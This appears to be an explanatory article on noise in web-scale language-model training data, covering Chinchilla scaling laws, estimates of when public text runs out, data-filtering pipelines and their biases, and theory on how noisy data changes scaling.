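# Noise in Web-Scale Training Data: Limits on Scaling and on Explaining Models from Their Data

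## What is the training-data bottleneck, and what counts as noise?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection, called a corpus, from what came before. Most open corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. The training-data bottleneck is the prospect that the supply of usable text, rather than chips or money, will limit how far developers can scale pretraining. How near that limit is depends on how much text exists and how much of it is worth training on. The web contains a great deal of noise, meaning garbled, repeated, irrelevant or false text.

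### Tokens, loss and epochs

A model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In ordinary English, a token averages about 0.8 words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these penalties. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

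An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. Dataset size can differ from the amount of training because it counts each item once, however often the model goes over it (Our World in Data, 2026). In practice, developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. The corpus for Chinchilla, a model DeepMind built in 2022, included Wikipedia 3.4 times over but only about a fifth of the available news articles.

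### The Chinchilla law

Chinchilla gave its name to the scaling law that most of this field starts from. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted the final losses with

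L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor with unlimited size and data would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues call it the "entropy of natural text". The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from using a network with only N parameters, even if it is perfectly trained. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The coefficients A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

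The data term, 410.7/D^0.28, is about 0.18 nats at 1 trillion tokens, 0.09 at 10 trillion, and 0.05 at 100 trillion. Every tenfold increase in text cuts the term roughly in half, so the first nine trillion extra tokens reduce it by about 0.085 nats and the next ninety trillion by about half as much.

Small differences in loss can go with visible differences in ability. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same training compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

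The comparison also shows why the law made data matter so much. Training takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic), so for a fixed budget a developer must trade parameters against tokens. Minimising the loss under that constraint leads to the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that at the best allocation one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens buy the same reduction in loss. If α and β are equal, the condition fixes the ratio D/N at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies this near-equality of the exponents as the reason why the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely moves with scale. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier practice, following a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, had been to grow the model much faster than the data, and GPT-3 and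 Gopher had between one and two tokens per parameter.

Under the 20-to-1 rule, the number of tokens required grows with the square root of compute, so a training run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. In current practice, 20 to 1 is close to a minimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss at a given training budget. Developers who expect to serve a model to many users often prefer a smaller one trained on far more text than the rule prescribes, because it is cheaper to run. These "overtrained" models use up the supply of text faster.

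The published constants have not held up. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Two mistakes explain most of the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens, and their fitting procedure had stopped before it converged. Their constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind used 20 for Chinchilla. The new fit implies around 20.

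With the revised constants, going from 1 to 10 trillion tokens lowers the data term from about 0.085 to 0.037 nats, a smaller reduction than with the original constants. These numbers are still very uncertain, since the standard error on B is 1,293. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that when the formula was used to predict the loss of large runs from small ones, its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The law is useful for understanding the general trade-off between model size and data, but poorly suited to forecasting a particular model's loss to the second decimal.

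### How much text is there?

If the number of tokens a training run needs grows with the square root of compute, and compute grows several-fold each year, a run will eventually need as much text as exists. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of when. It puts the effective stock of public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80 percent chance that a single training run will use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

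The full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first posted under the same title and later reworked, builds the estimate up from web pages. They use the size of Google's index as a proxy for the size of the searchable web, which they put at about 250 billion pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens, while a simulation over the uncertain ranges gives a median of 510 trillion. They then keep only the 10 to 40 percent that they judge good enough to train on, and scale that amount up by at most a factor of five because a model can benefit from several passes over the same text.

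As a check, they also estimated the stock from the number of internet users and how much those users post. This gives about 3,100 trillion tokens, but the total includes private messages and social media behind logins. Much of that text is legally out of reach, and they expect it to be of lower quality. Adding all of it would postpone the date by only about a year and a half.

The training sets of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 grew about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues averaged that trend with a second projection, based on expected compute and an assumed 20 tokens per parameter. In the combined projection, demand reaches the available stock of text in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOPs. Overtraining would make this happen sooner, in 2027 if developers use five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and in 2025 if they use a hundred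 times the optimal ratio.

The forecast is more robust than the uncertainty in its inputs suggests. Because demand grows 2.4-fold each year, even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text shifts the date when demand reaches the stock by under three years. A change in the trend of demand, or in judgments about which text is usable, would undermine the forecast.

Epoch AI's earlier forecast failed because it underestimated how much web text was good enough to train on, not because it missed a large part of the web. In 2022 the institute expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it assumed there were about 10 trillion tokens of it. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The forecast had assumed that only a limited amount of web text could match the quality of books and scientific papers, but later experiments found that carefully filtered web text could outperform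 such curated collections. That finding raised the estimate about fivefold, and allowing for repeated passes over the same text raised it another two to five times.

As of October 2026, the forecast window has opened, but no public evidence shows that anyone has reached the limit. In Epoch AI's running count of training datasets, the largest has tens of trillions of words, roughly a tenth of what Common Crawl holds before filtering, and language datasets grow 3.7 times a year. *AI in 2030* (Epoch AI, 2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives 2.7 times a year for general-purpose systems. The largest datasets typically had 10 trillion tokens in 2024. They would reach 400 trillion, the effective stock at the 2028 crossing, in about three years at the faster rate or four at the slower one. That would be 2027 or 2028, close to the original median.

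The evidence for any such date is thin because the companies with the largest models often don't disclose their token counts. OpenAI published none for GPT-4 and Google none for Gemini Ultra, so a developer could exhaust the public stock without outsiders knowing. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* quotes Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, as saying that developers had already used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". The article gives no token count, and if Musk meant public text, his claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures.

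Running out of human-written text would not stop progress immediately. *AI in 2030* describes such text as increasingly scarce but projects that machine-generated text and other media will keep training runs growing until 2030. Developers could also train larger models on the same corpus. Using the Chinchilla law, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with a corpus of 300 trillion tokens, this could match the gains from up to another hundredfold of scaling model and data in balance. Gains would then level off, because enlarging the model does not reduce the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data. With the 2022 constants, that part would stay at about 0.04 nats.

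### Four kinds of noise

The estimate depends on what counts as "usable" data, a term that Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge they define only vaguely. They count one dataset as better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. That is a sensible way to rank datasets after training, but it does not identify what is wrong with a given page. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) start from older database research, which grades records by qualities such as accuracy, completeness and uniqueness. For language models, they combine corruption, thin coverage, repetition and machine-generated text into one score between 0 and 1. A single score is convenient in a formula, but the defects of web text affect a model in quite different ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

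The plainest case is random or garbled text, such as broken character encodings, scraps of binary files, and misread scans. If every token is drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary, there is nothing to learn. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the lowest possible average loss on such text is ln(100,000), or about 11.5 nats per token, regardless of model size or training time.

Irrelevant or templated text has almost the opposite statistics. Cookie notices, navigation menus and machine-filled product listings are very easy to predict once a model has trained on a few hundred of them. They add little to the loss, but they take up training steps that could have gone to more informative text. Relevance depends on the model's purpose. A table of football results, for example, is irrelevant to a programming assistant but useful to a model built for sports reference.

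Duplicates can be good text. A news agency story on four hundred sites may be accurate and well written, but a model learns little from the later copies that it did not learn from the first. Accidental duplicates also differ from planned repetition, such as Chinchilla's 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia, because nobody chose which press releases would be copied most often across the web.

False statements are the hardest kind of noise to detect from the loss. A page that gives the wrong year for a battle is fluent, on topic and perhaps unique, so detecting the error requires checking it against the facts. If the error is common on the web, a model that has learned it will predict new web text slightly better, so the loss can improve as the model becomes less accurate.

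All four differ from the natural unpredictability of language. A competent model can be nearly certain of the next word after "The capital of France is", but not after "She opened the door and saw", because many continuations would be good English. The writer's choice there is information, even though no model could have predicted it, and removing every surprising sentence from a corpus would make the corpus worse. This unpredictability belongs in the E term of the Chinchilla law.

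The entropy of proper language and the noise from garbled text are distinct in principle but hard to measure separately. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to the loss on training text, which served as an estimate of the loss on fresh text from the same source. Their irreducible loss, E, must therefore include any garbled text that survived in the corpus, along with the entropy of proper language. If one percent of the tokens a model is tested on were in documents of pure random strings, the average loss would rise by about 0.1 nats, which is more than the reduction the 2022 law predicts from increasing the data from 1 to 10 trillion tokens. If the test text is clean and only the training corpus is noisy, E doesn't change, but the corpus is worth fewer tokens than it contains. Researchers call that smaller number the effective data, meaning the amount of clean, fresh text that would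 have given the same loss. E also can't be observed directly, and the 2022 fit and its 2024 correction disagree about it by 0.13 nats even though they used the same training runs.

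## Why can noise not be cleanly removed from a web-scale corpus?

Noise can make a corpus worth fewer tokens than it contains, so developers try to remove it before training. They run the raw text, called the pool, through a series of automatic filters that discard most of it. A model trained on what remains usually does better than one trained on the pool with the same compute, but the filters always miss some noise and discard a good deal of useful text.

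### From raw pages to a training corpus

Common Crawl stores web pages as HTML, the code from which a browser builds a page. A pipeline therefore needs an extractor, a program that separates the main text from menus, advertisements and layout code. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the same pages through three common extractors and applied identical filters to the output. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61 percent passed with only one. Whether a page passes as good text therefore often depends on the extractor rather than on what the page's author wrote. The choice of extractor matters most for tables, which jusText generally deletes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on jusText's version of pages with tables scored 1.6 on a test of questions about tables, compared with 11.9 when resiliparse was used.

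After extraction, developers filter billions of documents with rules that take little compute. A language classifier estimates how likely each document is to be in English, and developers drop those that score below a threshold. A repetition rule rejects a document if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short word sequences are identical. A stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which keyword lists and garbled strings tend to lack. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a widely copied set of such rules, along with a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies of the same page. Finally, a quality classifier scores the remaining documents, and developers keep the highest-scoring ones.

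In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much text survives filtering in a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They applied three of the rules separately, then the full RefinedWeb rules, then the whole pipeline of DCLM-Baseline, an open English corpus from 2024.

| Filter | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English rule alone | 28.2% | 189 million |
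| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Full RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb rules, deduplication, quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

If the English, repetition and stop-word rules worked independently, applying all three would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4 percent. The full RefinedWeb rules include these three and several more, yet leave twice that much, so the rules must largely remove the same documents. A page in Turkish, for instance, fails the English rule and also has few English stop words.

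Most of the loss comes from the language rule, which also removes good text, such as a Turkish newspaper that would be useful to a model meant to know Turkish. The 2.1 percent is therefore not a measure of how much of the web is worth training on. Of the English text alone, the RefinedWeb rules keep a little under half and DCLM-Baseline keeps about 7 percent. On the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, the DCLM pipeline left 3.8 trillion, or 1.6 percent. This share is lower than 2.1 percent probably because a small sample contains few copies of the same page for deduplication to remove.

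None of these steps checks facts, so fluent, original pages with false statements pass every one of them.

### Why every filter makes mistakes

Nobody can read an entire web-scale corpus, which is the first reason to think that noise cannot be cleanly removed from it. At 250 words a minute, without a break, one person would need about 1.5 million years to read the 240-trillion-token pool and 23,000 years to read the part that DCLM-Baseline keeps. Developers can read samples to estimate how often a filter errs, but they cannot tell which of the billions of unread pages it got wrong. Readers also disagree about what to remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences as harmful, and the annotators disagreed on 15 percent.

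Developers therefore judge quality by a measurable proxy that tends to go with good text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) says that "high-quality" has no clear definition in pretraining. Most quality classifiers are trained to distinguish a trusted reference set, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. But the survey also notes that no reference set contains every kind of good text. A classifier also has to be small to run on trillions of tokens.

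Any proxy for quality lets some junk through and discards some good text, and the amount of each grows with the corpus. Suppose a pool holds 10 trillion tokens, 20 percent of them junk, and a filter removes 95 percent of the junk and 10 percent of the good text. The filter misses 100 billion of the 2 trillion junk tokens, a third of the number Gopher trained on. It also discards 800 billion of the 8 trillion good tokens, more than half the number Chinchilla trained on. Doubling the pool at the same error rates doubles both amounts.

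The share of junk in the result, 1.4 percent, stays the same however large the pool is, and it affects the average loss more than the raw count does. But the share depends heavily on how dirty the pool was before filtering. If 80 percent of the pool were junk, the same filter would leave 400 billion junk tokens alongside 1.8 trillion good ones, and almost a fifth of the training text would be junk. A developer who wants a cleaner corpus from such a pool must set a stricter threshold and lose more good text, which is a problem when text is running short.

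Even a filter that made no errors would have trouble separating noise from useful text, because a document that is useless for one purpose can be useful for another. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, compared two filtered corpora by training test models on 350 billion tokens from each. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose pages were chosen for their educational value, scored higher on exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, while models trained on DCLM, which contains more conversational writing, scored higher on two tests of common sense. Neither corpus is cleaner in a way that would determine which pages to delete.

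If all this is right, no filter can remove all the noise without also removing some data that isn't noise. An imperfect filter can still be well worth using. Its value depends largely on how good the proxy is, and experiments on proxy quality have had surprising results.

### What a quality classifier selects

The usual argument for a quality classifier is that developers have too little excellent reference text to train on, so they need to find similar text on the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers find such text in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*). They found that a classifier can raise benchmark scores without making the model any better at predicting the reference text.

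Their pool was RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. The reference sets included OpenOrca (3 million machine-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-rich documents), a set of mathematical web pages, and the questions of ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark. They turned every document into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, then trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell reference documents from pool documents. The classifier gives each pool document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter keeps the top fraction k. They then trained models of 350 million parameters on the filtered data for many values of k, always with enough text that none was repeated.

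Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as k shrank, but it dipped at the strictest settings when the mathematical pages were the reference set. Loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter, for every reference set except ARC-Easy itself. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

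The explanation lies in what the score measures. An ideal classifier would give document x the score

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

where p_HQ(x) is the probability of the document in the high-quality reference set and p_LQ(x) its probability in the low-quality pool. Only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose recipes make up 10 percent of both the reference set and the pool, while explanations of chemistry make up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.01 percent of the pool. The recipes score 0.5 and the chemistry 0.99. A strict filter keeps the chemistry and drops the recipes, although the reference set contains ten times as many recipes. High scores go to text that is unlike the ordinary web as well as like the reference.

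The rise in loss fits this account. If a model had learned the filtered corpus perfectly, its loss on the reference set would be

H(HQ) + KL(HQ ‖ filtered)

where H(HQ), the entropy of the reference text, is the same for every filter, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the filtered corpus represents the reference set. A higher loss then means that the filter has moved the corpus away from the reference. Models this small fall well short of perfect learning, so the formula is a guide and not a measurement.

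To see which reference documents filtering hurt, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. Reference sets contain weak documents too, and these tend to resemble the noisy web, so the classifier in effect filters the reference set along with the pool. This seems to be useful, since further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, while further training on the full set did not.

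A method that imitates the reference set more closely should then score worse on benchmarks. Importance sampling draws pool documents so that their mix matches the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference, it gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier but also lower benchmark accuracy. Closer imitation helped when ARC-Easy was both the reference set and the test.

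Nait Saada and colleagues claim that training on filtered text can work better than training on the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the pool and treated the selection as a new, practically unlimited reference set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with this selection as its reference, and a model trained on the top 1 percent by the new scores reached 53.8 percent. But the new reference set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large library of edited books.

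Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of quality that needs no reference set. It compares the losses of two models on dirty text, one trained on clean text and the other on the dirty text. If the first model does at least as well, the clean text is "better data-conditioned". This can happen in practice because clean text is easier to learn from, but it could never happen with unlimited training, because the best preparation for a distribution is the distribution itself. When they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in a growing share of documents, their test mostly ranked the corpora in the expected order. The classifier's scores produced no such ranking. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5 percent better than models trained on that 5 percent did.

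The classifier scored pages partly on length rather than quality. It favored short pages because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and this bias disappeared only when the web examples used to train the classifier were equally short. Most of these experiments used small models and a single benchmark, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to large models, but the argument about the ratio doesn't depend on model size.

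### When stricter filtering hurts

Doubts about classifiers go back at least to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021). Gao rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, with a classifier trained to distinguish raw Common Crawl from pages that Reddit users had linked to. He varied the filter to discard between 41 and 93 percent of documents. He drew enough raw text to end up with 40 gigabytes each time, so a stricter filter did not reduce the amount of training data. He trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks.

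Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tasks showed no clear trend, but the strictest filter did best on almost none of them. GPT-3's filter had been stricter still, discarding about 98.7 percent. Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Mild filtering removes obvious rubbish, on which the proxy and true quality agree. Once the remaining documents are mostly decent, stricter filtering increasingly favours those that superficially resemble whatever Reddit users link to.

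He checked this by measuring the share of documents in each training set that resembled books. If the filter were selecting for quality, that share should have risen as the filter got stricter, because junk does not resemble books. It held steady until the filter discarded about 60 percent of documents, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier.

Nait Saada and colleagues mostly saw benchmark accuracy keep rising where Gao saw it start to fall. They used different reference sets from Gao's and relied mainly on one benchmark, and Gao did not expect his thresholds to transfer to other classifiers or tasks. Developers probably have to find the turning point separately for each pipeline.

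### Whose text the filters drop

Average scores can hide losses that affect only particular kinds of writing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) looked for such losses in C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from one month of Common Crawl. The English part of that crawl held 1.4 trillion tokens. Most of C4's filtering rules together cut it to 198 billion, and a rule removing every document that contained a word from a banned list cut it to 156 billion. The list originally kept a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases.

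Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the banned documents by topic and found that only 31 percent fell in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Unlike the topic finding, these figures depend on a dialect model trained on tweets, which may have labelled some explicit pages by their vocabulary and so exaggerated the gap.

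Quality filters remove more pages from some kinds of website than from others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had written the sites, and ran ten quality and language filters on other pages from them. DeepMind's rules for Gopher removed 47 percent of pages from one group of fashion sites but 19 percent from legal sites. Regional differences were smaller, at 31 percent for Eastern Asia and 26 percent for Northern Europe. Not all of these removals were mistakes. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered groups, they found that many with low scores for English were lists of product names, where the content had probably been in the pictures.

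In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters for harmful text, including the word list used to filter C4. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The study's two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they read. This share can't be generalised to the whole web because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. The filters also missed harmful text. MD-Judge, a language model built to detect unsafe text, flagged as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that all four filters had let through.

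It is harder to say how much of the imbalance in a finished corpus comes from filtering. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) found that the amount of text on cultural topics in FineWeb (the parent corpus of FineWeb-Edu) and its multilingual successor varies more than a hundredfold between world regions. The web itself is very uneven, and an audit of the text left after filtering can't separate the two causes.

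### What better filters can and cannot fix

None of these faults is a reason for a developer with a fixed training budget to stop filtering. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results of all at low compute, although unfiltered text could outperform filtered text at high compute, which makes them sceptical of filters in the long run. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 276 billion tokens each and varied how much text the DCLM classifier let through. Loosening it from the top 11 percent to the top 18 percent lowered the MMLU score from 52.9 to 47.4, although the average over a broader set of tasks hardly moved. A drop of that size suggests that a classifier can matter a lot, though these are single runs and the ranking of filters can change with scale.

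Newer pipelines use large language models to judge text quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings across the whole pool. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) applied the idea to single lines, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the low-quality lines still present in FineWeb. A GPT-2 model trained without those lines matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of one trained on the unfiltered text, while using less data. Language models are also improving extraction. *AICC* (2025) used one to extract text from HTML, and a judge model preferred the result to a standard extractor's output in 72 percent of 10,000 comparisons.

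These methods weaken the claim that nobody can read the corpus, since a model could read it given enough compute. Running a model over a token takes about a third as much compute as training it on that token, so a 70-billion-parameter judge would need roughly 3.4 × 10^25 FLOPs to read all 240 trillion tokens once. That is nearly 60 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, but only about 7 percent of the 5 × 10^26 FLOPs that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest recent training runs. Applying the low-compute rules first would reduce the total to about an eighth. To use less compute, *TBDFiltering* (2026) proposes grouping similar documents and estimating each group's quality from a few judgments.

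Most developers still rely on a small classifier that only roughly reproduces the judge's grades. For the Portuguese corpus of *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.57 when it had to reproduce a judge's five quality grades, and 0.79 when it only had to separate good from bad. (F1 combines the rate of false alarms with the rate of misses, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) A developer who could afford to run the judge on the whole corpus would avoid this error but not the judge's own mistakes.

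Those mistakes give reason to think that the problem of proxies will persist. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a tidier page could well be better training text. But when people rated 100 pages by the same written criteria as the judge, their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. These pages were chosen because their scores changed most under rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller. The gap still suggests that the judge itself rewards style, as does the small copy of it.

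Better tools can reduce both kinds of error at once, keeping less junk and discarding less usable text. When Li and colleagues combined the pages that survived under any of their three extractors, and loosened the classifier for two of them, they got 71 percent more tokens than DCLM-Baseline at about the same average benchmark score. Another round of deduplication would reduce that gain to at most 58 percent. The standard pipeline had therefore been discarding a large amount of usable text, some of which developers can recover without admitting much more junk. The remaining errors will still grow with the size of the pool, but there will be fewer of them at any given size.

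Even a more accurate filter cannot cleanly remove noise, because text has many uses and what counts as noise depends on the use. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that in French, filtering with a classifier trained on DCLM's reference data improved results, while filtering with one trained on FineWeb-Edu's did no better than leaving the text unfiltered. *SmolLM2* mixed 60 percent FineWeb-Edu with 40 percent DCLM because that blend came close to the better of the two corpora on most of its benchmarks. Other benchmarks might well have led to a different blend.

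## How does noise change scaling when it can be controlled?

Nobody knows exactly how much noise a web corpus contains, so researchers usually measure its effect by taking data they trust and corrupting a known share of it. The main question is whether noise raises the coefficient B or lowers the exponent β in the scaling law's data term, B/D^β. If it only raises B, a developer can compensate by using a fixed multiple of the text, say 1.5 times as much at every scale. If it lowers β, the multiple grows with scale. Suppose noise cut β from 0.37 to 0.30 and the clean and noisy curves met at 1 billion tokens. Matching 1 trillion clean tokens would then take five times as much noisy text, and matching 100 trillion would take about fifteen times as much.

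### What a noisy example is worth

Statisticians worked out the simplest cases decades ago. Take a set of yes-or-no labels, coded as +1 and −1, in which each label has been flipped with probability η regardless of the item it belongs to. Items whose true label is +1 now have an average label of (1 − η) − η, or 1 − 2η, so the signal has shrunk by that factor. A learner that knows η can divide by 1 − 2η to restore the signal, but this also multiplies the variance of its estimates by 1/(1 − 2η)². Since variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, D noisy labels are worth only

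D_eff = D(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. Subramanyam and colleagues trace this result to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988.

When η = 0.1, the factor is 0.8² = 0.64, so a million labels, a tenth of them wrong, are as useful as 640,000 clean ones. Identifying and deleting the 100,000 wrong labels would leave 900,000 clean ones, so not knowing which are wrong loses the equivalent of 260,000 clean labels. The factor falls to 0.25 at η = 0.25, 0.04 at η = 0.4, and 0 at η = 0.5, where the labels are random.

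The usual model of noise in numerical answers adds a Gaussian (bell-shaped) random error with variance σ² to each true value. The mean of D such observations has variance σ²/D, so they are equivalent to D/σ² observations with variance 1, and doubling the variance halves the effective amount of data. This formula can compare different levels of noise, but it can't compare noisy data with error-free data, because each error-free observation would count as infinitely many noisy ones.

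In both cases noise multiplies D by a constant c. The data term becomes B/(cD)^β, or (B/c^β)/D^β, so the coefficient rises and the exponent does not change. With c = 0.64 and the revised Chinchilla value of β, 0.37, the data term is 18 percent higher at every scale, and 1.56 times as much data cancels the increase.

Cleaning labels doesn't always help. Suppose ten people judge whether a message is spam and seven say yes. A majority vote turns this into "spam" and throws away the information that the case was doubtful. *How Many Labelers Do You Have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies this trade-off in a simplified model and finds that a learner with access to all the votes can more easily produce well-calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often each answer is right. This advantage depends on the learner having a fairly accurate model of how people label, and without one,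 majority votes are safer. A language model would likewise learn the wrong probabilities from a corpus in which every sentence ended in its most likely word.

### When noise changes the exponent

The clearest case of noise changing the exponent is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number for a new item from the known answers for similar items. The kernel is a formula that scores how similar two items are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the new item's similarities to the training items. The "ridge" is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the predictor from fitting every training answer exactly. The method is far simpler than a language model, but theorists can calculate its error, and very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods under some conditions.

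In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) calculated how the error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. They describe a task by its capacity, α, and its source, r. The capacity (unrelated to the α of the Chinchilla law) measures how strongly the data vary along a few main directions, where the k-th direction has variance k^(−α). The source measures how much the true answer depends on those main directions, so a larger r means an easier task. The training answers carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². No predictor can avoid that noise on new answers, so Cui and colleagues track the excess error, the mean squared error minus σ².

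If λ is tuned for each n, the excess error first falls as

n^(−2α min(r, 1))

and, once n is large enough, as

n^(−2α min(r, 1) / (1 + 2α min(r, 1)))

When α = 2 and r = 0.5, the exponent is 2 at first and 2/3 later, so ten times as much data cuts the excess error 100-fold at first but only 4.6-fold later. With σ = 0.01, the fast rate lasts until n is around 100 and the slow rate has set in by around 10,000, ignoring constant factors that the theory does not supply. With σ = 0.1, these values fall to around 10 and 100. Weaker noise delays the slowdown but does not prevent it. Cui and colleagues point out that with very little noise, the slow rate might appear only with an astronomical amount of data.

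With few examples, the predictor learns the main directions well and fits the noise using the many minor ones, which hardly affect its predictions. Once it has learned the main directions, it can improve only by learning the minor ones, which requires separating the signal from the noise.

The excess error also depends on the penalty. Without one, the error eventually levels off at a value proportional to σ², however much data the learner gets. If the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the data grow, it suppresses the noise throughout, and no crossover occurs. These distinctions resolved an apparent contradiction between earlier papers, some of which had reported much faster rates than classical theory allowed. The fast rates came from noiseless data, while the classical ones came from noisy data with a tuned penalty.

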